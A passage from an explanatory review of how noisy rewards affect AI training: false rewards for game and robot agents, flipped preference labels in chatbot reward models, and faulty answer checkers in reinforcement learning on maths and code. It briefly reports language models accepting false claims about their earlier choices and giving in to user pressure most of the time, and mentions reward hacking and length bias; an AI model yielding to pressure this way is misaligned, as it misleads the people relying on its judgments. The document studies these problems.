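Huang and colleagues also analyze the problem theoretically, treating the language reward as an estimate of future task reward. If the estimate is never too high, there is an upper limit on how far it can mislead the agent. Missing rewards only lower the estimate, so the limit still applies. A single overestimate can violate the condition, and the limit is then no longer guaranteed. This doesn't prove that false positives always do more harm, because the actual damage may be small even without a proven limit. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't rigorously extended the theory to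 reward models that look at the agent's history.

False negatives do matter in some settings. *TinyV* (2025) studied language models trained on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker sometimes rejects correct answers. Reducing those rejections made training faster and the final models better. The difference may again depend on how common good behaviour is. A language model that already solves half its problems gives a checker many correct answers to reject, while a new game agent does very little that could be wrongly rejected.

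### A one-time reward above a threshold

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) to reduce false positives while accepting a few more false negatives. It changes the usual language reward in two ways.

First, the agent receives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity score passes a threshold, so it can no longer build up reward from many mediocre scores. The threshold was set so that about 90% of clip and instruction pairs known to be correct passed.

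Second, it gives a smaller reward for instructions that pass the threshold suspiciously often. The reward is 1 − p, where p is the instruction's share of all passes in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 70% of all passes, perhaps because the model detects ladder-climbing everywhere, completing it earns only 0.3. An instruction with 1% of the passes earns 0.99.

The table shows the effect on PixL2R's agents.

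| Language reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Original PixL2R + novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Full BiMI + novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in Montezuma, where falling off cliffs now earned very little. In Crafter the one-time reward helped, but the full version scored 15% lower than the original. A Crafter player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, so "drink water" often passes the threshold correctly. BiMI discounts frequent rewards, whether the frequency comes from errors or from a repetitive task.

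The researchers mostly compare BiMI with the original language rewards, which makes it look better than a comparison with novelty alone would. Novelty alone scored 0.174 in Montezuma, 55.5 in Minigrid and 19.7 in Crafter. BiMI without novelty scored lower in every game. BiMI with novelty scored about 53% higher than novelty alone in Montezuma, roughly the same in Minigrid and much lower in Crafter. The language instructions therefore clearly helped in one of the three games, after a fair amount of work on the reward.

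Other researchers have since used similar remedies. The reward model in *VLAW* (2026) answers yes or no to whether a robot has succeeded, but it answered yes too often. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand.

Gumbsch and colleagues left their model unchanged and rewrote the instruction. A second model proposed new wordings, and the program kept the ones that worked best on a few demonstrations. When comparing wordings, the program weighted the rate of correctly rejected failures 100 times as heavily as the rate of correctly recognised successes, whereas Youden's index weights the two equally. Robots trained with the improved instructions learned better than those trained with the original ones.

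Such a lopsided weighting can favor wordings that never give any reward, since they have no false positives. The search did get stuck on wordings like that, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. Gumbsch and colleagues started with an instruction that was already accurate and correctly spelled, and the improvement came from describing in more detail what counts as success. Crowdworkers who write "jump" for every kind of leap don't provide that detail.

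### How much of this applies to LEARN

Huang and colleagues multiplied the similarity score by a constant and added it to the game's reward at every step, without subtracting the previous score as potential-based shaping does. With LEARN's formula and a final score of 0, an agent that gained reward from a high score during a fall would lose it when the score dropped or the attempt ended. Some of the harm they measured may therefore come from adding raw scores. Training the same agents with both formulas would show how much, but they don't report such a test.

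They also chose games with long tasks, where reward errors could build up and the harm would be visible, and rejected several common robot and control benchmarks because the tasks were too short. This is a reasonable way to study the problem, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often the problem occurs.

LEARN's tasks were short, and its agents also had the task reward to correct them. Even without language, they reached the goal hundreds of times on average, so an agent misled by a bad score would usually find the real reward soon. In the three Montezuma rooms above, plain PPO never reached the goal. An agent there could collect false rewards throughout training and never discover that other behavior earned more reward.

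False rewards can still do harm when tasks are short. The robot that never fitted its nut onto the peg was doing a task from MetaWorld, one of the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had rejected as too short. It failed because the raw score was its only reward. LEARN had short tasks, a task reward and a formula that cancels most errors, and it probably needed all three to benefit so much from rough descriptions.

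Robot developers often have none of the three, so the accuracy of their reward model matters a lot. *RoboReward* (2026) documents simple mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had successfully opened a drawer. According to *Better Reward Models for Robots*, a robot trained on Gemini's rewards opened a drawer in 45% of attempts. The success rate was 80% with rewards from a model trained on failures as well as successes, and 90% with rewards assigned by people.

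Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found the same optimism in three recent robot reward models. They checked how often each model ranked two recorded attempts in the same order as human judges. The models agreed with the judges on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models kept raising its score.

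Tian and colleagues blame training data that consists mostly of successes. They tested this by showing one of the models examples of failure before it scored anything. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for those videos improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones.

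Clips of expert play don't show most of what a new agent will do, however well workers describe them. Anyone collecting crowdsourced descriptions who has money left after the first batch might do better to spend it on descriptions of clips of bad play than on correcting the spelling.

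## How many preference labels can be wrong before a reward model fails?

Chatbots usually lack the protection that LEARN's agents had. Open questions have no game score to reward a good answer, so the chatbot trains on the raw scores of a reward model, which usually learned from preference labels. In the experiments below, reversing a random 10% of these labels did little harm, reversing 20–30% did moderate harm, and reversing 50% left nothing to learn from. Errors with a pattern did more damage. When the errors depended on the length of the responses, a 10% error rate left one training method performing little better than guessing.

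### From clicks to scores

A reward model for a chatbot is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. The preference labels it trains on record which response a labeler chose but don't include scores.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

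P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

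Suppose ten people compare A with B and seven choose A. The average loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a probability of 0.7, which requires a score difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85. If two of the seven had clicked B by mistake, the split would be five to five and the best difference would be 0. Datasets often have only one label per pair, so the model has to combine evidence from many similar pairs.

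### Disagreement without carelessness

Under this formula, even careful people often choose the lower-scoring response. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of labels were wrong for this reason, since none of the simulated judges was lazy or hostile.

Two such judges would agree with each other only a little more often than the 50% expected by chance. If each independently picks the better response 66.4% of the time on every pair, they agree on 0.664² + 0.336², or 55%, of pairs. The figure would be somewhat higher if some pairs were much easier than others.

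Real people do about as well. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers chose the better of two chatbot responses. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 Prolific workers judged pairs from the same dataset and matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

Some of this disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error, since one person may want a short answer and another a thorough one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats labelling as two steps. A person first forms a preference, roughly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, and then something such as a distraction or deliberate tampering may flip the label. Only the flip is a labelling error, but with one label per pair, nobody can tell from the data whether a label was flipped.

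### How noisy are public datasets?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
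| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These are automatic flags, not the results of people rechecking the labels, and the figure for HH-RLHF is probably too high. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half of 321,600, so Pan and colleagues seem to have treated each response as a separate example, good if the worker chose it and bad if not. But a worker can correctly choose a poor response over a worse one, and a program that checks only the chosen response may well flag it.

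There is another reason to doubt the 39%. If that many choices were unpredictable errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels. But the smaller of two models that Wu trained on HH-RLHF matched more than 65% on pairs it hadn't trained on.

The low figures could understate the error rate, because Cleanlab catches only labels that break a pattern. If a language model always rates long answers highly, its ratings are predictable and Cleanlab will flag few of them. According to Wu, correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug months after release, by inspecting the data by hand. The 6.1% figure may describe the corrected version.

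Wu estimates the noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. This also seems low. If the two groups were equally reliable and erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each chose the worse response about 25% of the time. Some of that would be honest disagreement, though, so 10–15% may be about right for mistakes alone.

### Swapped choices that people didn't notice

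In another experiment, Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. After half of the choices, Wu displayed the selected response on a new page and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, Wu secretly displayed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants objected in 18 of the 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

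In 21% of cases, people justified the swapped response by citing its content, as this participant did. In another 34.5%, their reasons fitted the response they had actually chosen. Most of the remaining explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either response.

The 91% isn't an estimate of how often labels are wrong, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen. Ordinary annotation software just records the click. The page also showed only one response, with no letter to identify it, so participants had little to help them notice a swap. Someone who missed all four swaps may still have chosen carefully all 20 times.

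The experiment suggests that written reasons are a weak check on labels. If a software bug reversed some choices, few workers would complain. A reviewer who compared every explanation with both responses could catch more, but would have caught at most 43.5% of the swaps in this experiment.

Wu gave a similar test to 15 language models that a developer might use instead of workers. When falsely told that they had preferred the other response, nine of them almost always corrected the mistake if their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Removing that reasoning raised the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim from 1.5% to 51.7%. Pressure worked better than deception, with the typical model giving in 91.4% of the time when a user disagreed and asked it to reconsider.

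### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu measured the damage from wrong labels by reversing the choice in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF training pairs and training reward models on the result. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times at each noise level and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) three times, then tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

The table gives the results for DeBERTa. At 50% noise, its accuracy was no better than guessing, so the 17.4 points it lost are roughly all the accuracy it had gained from training. The last column shows the other losses as a proportion of those 17.4 points.

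| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Share of what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% noise. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair at 10% noise but not at 30%, where the model learned a quarter less. With random flips, 30% noise is like having about a sixth of the data, so a loss of this size isn't surprising.

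The true losses of accuracy are probably larger than the measured ones, because the test labels contain errors too. If a random quarter of those labels are wrong, the measured loss is half the true loss.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so it must have gone from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. Some of these changes would probably happen in any retraining.

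Wu pays more attention to the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. According to curves fitted to the results, this gap halved at 16.3% noise for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. A developer could restore the gap by doubling every score, so the smaller gap matters mainly when the developer balances the scores against something else, such as a penalty for straying from the original chatbot, and doesn't readjust the balance.

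Both models are small. Wu notes that production reward models typically have 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and that larger models might tolerate more noise or might just make the damage harder to detect.

### A larger model and other training methods

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested how label noise affects a model with 8 billion parameters. Its training data, HelpSteer2, has seven grades of preference, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". When the researchers replaced a random 25% of the labels with arbitrary grades, the model's average RewardBench score fell from 0.843 to 0.804.

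This noise is milder than flipping 25% of labels. Only three of the seven grades favour the opposite response, so about 11% of all labels changed sides. The closest comparison is therefore Wu's 10% condition, where the loss was 0.9 points instead of 3.9.

The larger loss, 3.9 points, may be partly chance. The researchers also moved labels one grade up or down, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. RewardBench scores in those runs ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, and the run in which every label moved scored highest. Since scores varied by almost four points after nearly harmless changes, a single drop of that size is weak evidence of harm. On a second test, RM-Bench, the model trained with 25% arbitrary labels scored 0.655, and the one trained on clean labels scored 0.654.

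How many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate also depends on how it is trained. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) built each score from a small set of factors that can't be negative, which makes it harder for the model to learn accidental patterns. They trained on 40,000 pairs with 10–40% of labels flipped. At 40%, their model beat the standard one by up to 16.7% and did about as well as a standard model trained with 10–20% of labels flipped.

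*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that when half the preference labels were flipped, a standard reward model did no better than chance on RewardBench, while its own method performed much better. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is preferred, so the method's remaining accuracy must have come from elsewhere, presumably the language model's earlier training. The method also reached a higher peak with 10–20% noise than with none. The paper suggests that a little noise stops the model from relying on superficial cues. But a peak is only the best point in a training run, so this result is a poor reason to add errors to good data.

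### Hard pairs and long answers

Wu also flipped labels selectively. One version flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, where the responses are hardest to tell apart, and another flipped those on the 30% with the largest gaps.

Flipping the labels on the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models. With those labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, close to the 43.7% it reached with half of all labels flipped at random. Flipping the labels on the easy pairs changed 23% of rankings, not much more than the 20.4% changed by random flips at the same 30% rate.

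This result is odd because careful people already split almost evenly on close pairs, so those labels should carry little information, and reversing a clear choice should be more misleading. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. This is true of correct labels, but a reversed easy pair gets a very large weight in training and should push the model strongly in the wrong direction. The finding needs to be replicated on another dataset before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

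DeBERTa's scores also followed response length more closely as noise increased. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% noise. At 50%, where the labels were pure noise, the scores were bunched near zero, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between the scores' order and length.

The reward model can't have learned its length preference from the labels, since flipping a random half of them removes any overall preference for long or short answers. Perhaps the pretrained network already had this tendency and useful labels had been suppressing it.

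A reward model can have a length bias even without added noise. Duan and colleagues tested a standard reward model on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse responses are deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between the model's scores and response length was 0.488, compared with 0.123 for their own model.

### Picking the best of N responses

A developer can use a reward model to improve a chatbot's answers without training the chatbot further. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

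Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The clean reward model then scored the picks. Selection by a clean model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the noise increased, and at 50% noise the picks were effectively no better than random.

Meanwhile, every model's own scores kept rising as N grew, including those of the model trained on 50% noise. This would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of several numbers tends to increase as more numbers are added. One die averages 3.5, but the highest of four dice averages 5.2. A developer who sees only the reward model's own scores can't tell improvement from luck, and needs a separate judge.

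Wu's judge wasn't independent enough because it was a reward model trained on the same data, with the same existing errors and some of the same bias toward length. Without added noise, the judge was in effect a clean model scoring another clean model's picks, or its own, so part of the 0.335 may again come from the dice effect. The experiment shows that noisy models stopped agreeing with a clean one, but people might have rated the picks differently.

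Wu also didn't train a chatbot with the reward model. Best-of-N can only choose among responses the chatbot already writes, whereas training can gradually move the chatbot towards whatever the reward model overrates. Wu therefore expects noise to do more harm in full training.

### Trained chatbots and errors tied to length

Some evidence comes from trained chatbots. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained chatbots directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The chatbot learns to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and these likelihoods replace the reward model's scores.

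They trained Mistral-7B with one such method, SimPO, and measured how often an automatic judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length. Training raised that rate from 17.1% to 32.1% with the original labels, but only to 25.1% with 20% of the labels flipped at random. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since three more runs on unaltered labels scored between 30.4% and 33.0%. The flips removed nearly half of the improvement, while 20% noise removed only about 14% of what Wu's smaller reward model had learned. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a small loss of accuracy in the reward model evidently doesn't guarantee a small loss in the finished chatbot's performance.

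Cho and colleagues then compared random flips with flips that depend on length. In the second case they reversed labels so as to favour shorter responses. They trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on HH-RLHF with three methods:

- DPO, the standard method for training directly on preference pairs.
- Dr.DPO, a version designed to withstand noisy labels.
- GAPO, their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily upset by a small change to the network.

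The table shows how often each trained model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Method | Type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Dr.DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| DPO | By length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO | By length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
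| GAPO | By length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, Dr.DPO's accuracy fell by only 2 points. With 20% length-dependent flips, it fell by 17 points, to about chance, and at 40% Dr.DPO was wrong more often than right. Plain DPO had already dropped from 63.3% to 51.7% at 10%. It partly recovered at 20%, which suggests that individual figures could be off by a few points, but the gap between the two kinds of flip is far larger than that.

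Dr.DPO collapses, probably because it gives less weight to pairs that fit badly with what the model has learned so far. This works for random flips, which fit no pattern. But "shorter is better" is an easy rule to learn, and once the model has learned it, the flipped pairs fit well and many of the correct ones fit badly, so Dr.DPO gives those correct pairs less weight.

GAPO held up better than plain DPO when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped, although length-dependent flips also hurt it far more than random ones did. At 40%, both methods scored 52.0%.

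## Is a reward that is better than chance good enough?

For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preference labels. A program compares the chatbot's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. These checkers make mistakes too. In theory, a model still learns as long as the checker rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, and this seems to hold fairly well when the mistakes are random. It fails when a question's reference answer is wrong, because the checker then makes the same mistake every time.

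### Training on groups of answers

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each one a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. This gives the answer's advantage.
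4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failing one has about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

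### Why the sign of J matters

Suppose the checker rewards a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. A perfect checker has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The difference between the two is Youden's index:

J = a − b

J also equals 1 minus the share of right answers that the checker misses, minus the share of wrong answers that it rewards. A checker that decides by coin flip has J = 0.

If a share *p* of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward in a large group is (1 − p)a + pb. Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives

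right answers: a − (1 − p)a − pb = p(a − b) = pJ

wrong answers: b − (1 − p)a − pb = −(1 − p)(a − b) = −(1 − p)J

Since p and 1 − p can't be negative, the sign of J determines which answers score above average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their sign. The table shows three checkers for a model that gets half its answers right.

| Checker | J | Right answers, relative to average | Wrong answers, relative to average |
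|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Misses 30% of right answers, rewards 20% of wrong ones | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Misses 50% of right answers, rewards 60% of wrong ones | −0.1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The model improves about half as fast with the second checker as with a perfect one, but with the third it slowly learns to give wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a formula for how the share of wrong answers changes during training:

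rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. p falls towards 0 if J is positive, rises towards 1 if J is negative, and stays the same on average if J is 0. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because errors that leave J above zero slow learning without changing where the model ends up. The formula also shows that a model that never gets a question right (p = 1) can't start learning it, since it has no correct answers to reinforce.

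The slowdown can be worse than J suggests. By the same theory, a model late in training needs about three times as many steps to cut its remaining errors to a tenth if its checker is perfect, and about ten times as many if the checker misses some right answers.

"Rate, not fate" also assumes that only the reward influences training. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. Rad and colleagues show that training settles closer to the original model when the reward signal is weaker, so random errors lower the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

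### Random errors in a coding test

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the results of real tests, separately for each attempt. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, without the penalty for straying. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try.

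| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers missed | Solved after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 points |

The direction of the effect matches the theory in every row, and the gains are roughly proportional to J. All the runs stopped after the same number of steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that noise slows learning than that it leaves the final result unchanged.

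The loss in the last row is surprisingly large. A J of −0.1 should give a signal a tenth as strong as a perfect checker's, yet the model lost more than the model trained with a perfect checker gained. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer and longer answers. The software gave no reward to answers over its length limit, which would have pushed the true J further below zero.

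The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false rewards did more harm than missed ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their late-stage rates, but those favour the checker that misses nothing, which did worse here. A better explanation is that their formula divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, the checker that only misses answers rewards about 4% of attempts, while the one that only gives false rewards does so for about 74%. The rarer rewards have a smaller standard deviation, which makes the signal stronger. In the game experiments, false rewards did harm for a different reason, since they stopped agents from exploring.

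*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also found that models tolerate random errors in coding rewards. The researchers sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once, which turns every advantage A into −A. Reversing groups with probability p multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p, the same factor by which random flips weaken preference labels. Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of its clean score of 89.0 with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about 2 points at 30%, but did much worse at 40%.

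Even here, J doesn't capture everything that affects training. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of answers individually, the model's best score was 86.4. When they reversed 10% of whole groups, which gives the same J of 0.8, it was 89.1. The size of the gap is uncertain because they did only two runs with individual reversals. Reversing one answer also changes the average and standard deviation used for the other answers in its group, so equal average rewards don't guarantee equal average advantages.

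### Can a model learn from wrong answers?

Some earlier results seemed to show that models can learn even when J isn't positive. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several useless rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Training with correct reference answers raised its score by 29.1 points, compared with 24.1 points for wrong reference answers and 21.4 for random rewards.

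*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the reward for all answers to some questions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, it didn't learn, as the theory predicts for J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company, collapsed at only 30%, which J alone can't explain.

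In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argued that we can learn little from these results about real errors in reference answers. They first checked the answers that Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong, which came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and didn't match the reference. Of 20 they inspected by hand, eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the reference gave only one. In other cases, the checking program didn't recognise the same answer in a different format.

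Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each question, and used a checking program and a GPT-5 judge to find "wrong" answers that matched one of them. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 questions. Some right answers may still be labeled "wrong", because if only 16.4% of the "wrong" answers had been right, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time. But Zhu and Kang found no mistakes when they checked 100 of the judge's final decisions by hand.

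A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5–10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 was 5 points, so right answers in their data probably explain some of their result. Those right answers can't explain the gain from random rewards, which used no reference answers.

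The model trained on wrong answers still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt at a question, but it did up to 6.1 points worse when each had several attempts and needed only one success. Zhu and Kang conclude that the training had made the model more confident in answers it already favoured, without teaching it to solve new problems.

Smaller amounts of error did less damage. With 10% of the reference answers wrong, the average drop was 1.5 points, so "destructive" is a bit strong for data with occasional errors. With 50% wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more robust still scored 3.1–7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

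Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and together they corrected 372 (62%). Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected versions. On the same corrected test, the models scored 5.7–12.1 points lower when trained on the original version.

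This is probably the most useful result for anyone who buys human labels, because the errors were real. But most datasets should have fewer errors than one where 62% of entries needed correcting, so the loss would presumably be smaller.

### What the criticised authors say now

Neither Shao and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues appear to have published a direct reply. Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, a month before Zhu and Kang's appeared. The original abstract included the gain from wrong answers. The new one focuses on random rewards and says that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the machine-learning conference ICML takes the same position and recommends useless rewards as a control in future experiments. The two sides are fairly close on the practical question, since neither recommends training on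 wrong answers.

Researchers still disagree about why useless rewards raise scores. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much the probability of an answer can change in one step and, they argue, favours habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning by writing Python-style code without running it. Answers that do this tend to score better, and training on useless rewards raised their share from 65% to over 90%.

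*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different models and settings.

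It is hard to draw conclusions about noisy labels from a model that improves with random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse in the same experiments, so they are better for testing how much the labels contribute.

### Errors that return every time

Rad and colleagues studied a different kind of error from Zhu and Kang. In Rad's experiment, a right answer that was wrongly denied a reward could receive one on the next attempt. Over many attempts, right answers to every question earned more than wrong ones whenever J was positive. Plesner and colleagues also generated new errors each time a question came up, and they note that their experiments don't model a checker with persistent blind spots.

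A wrong reference answer causes the same error every time the checker uses it. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 but the reference answer is 15. The checker never rewards 12, so *a* = 0 and J = 0 − b, which can't be positive. If the model never answers 15, J is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes answers 15, J is negative and training makes 15 more likely.

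The average over a dataset can hide this. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions have correct references and a J of 1. The other 200 have wrong references, and a quarter of the model's wrong answers to them match the reference, so their J is −0.25. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.25) = 0.75. If all the errors were random, a J of 0.75 would only slow training. Here, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer on 200 questions, and more training on them makes this worse.

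Lv and colleagues' reversed questions were less harmful than wrong references in one way. Reversing the reward rewards every wrong answer equally, and wrong answers are often scattered, whereas a wrong reference rewards one particular answer. In Zhu and Kang's data, the model had already given that answer, which made it easy to learn. Their model's rewards were 149% higher on average when it trained on the wrong answers than on the correct ones.

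Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared two kinds of wrong reference when training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. One kind was text the model was very unlikely to write, and the other was wrong answers it was giving at the time. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics tests. The model scored 24.8 before training.

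| Wrong references | Model never gives the wrong answer | Model sometimes gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% of the references unusable, the model still improved by 11.4 points by learning from the 80 good ones. When the wrong references were answers the model could produce, it ended up below its starting score. Between 30% and 70%, the two kinds of error had similar effects, which is surprising if producible wrong answers mislead the model and unusable references only waste attempts.

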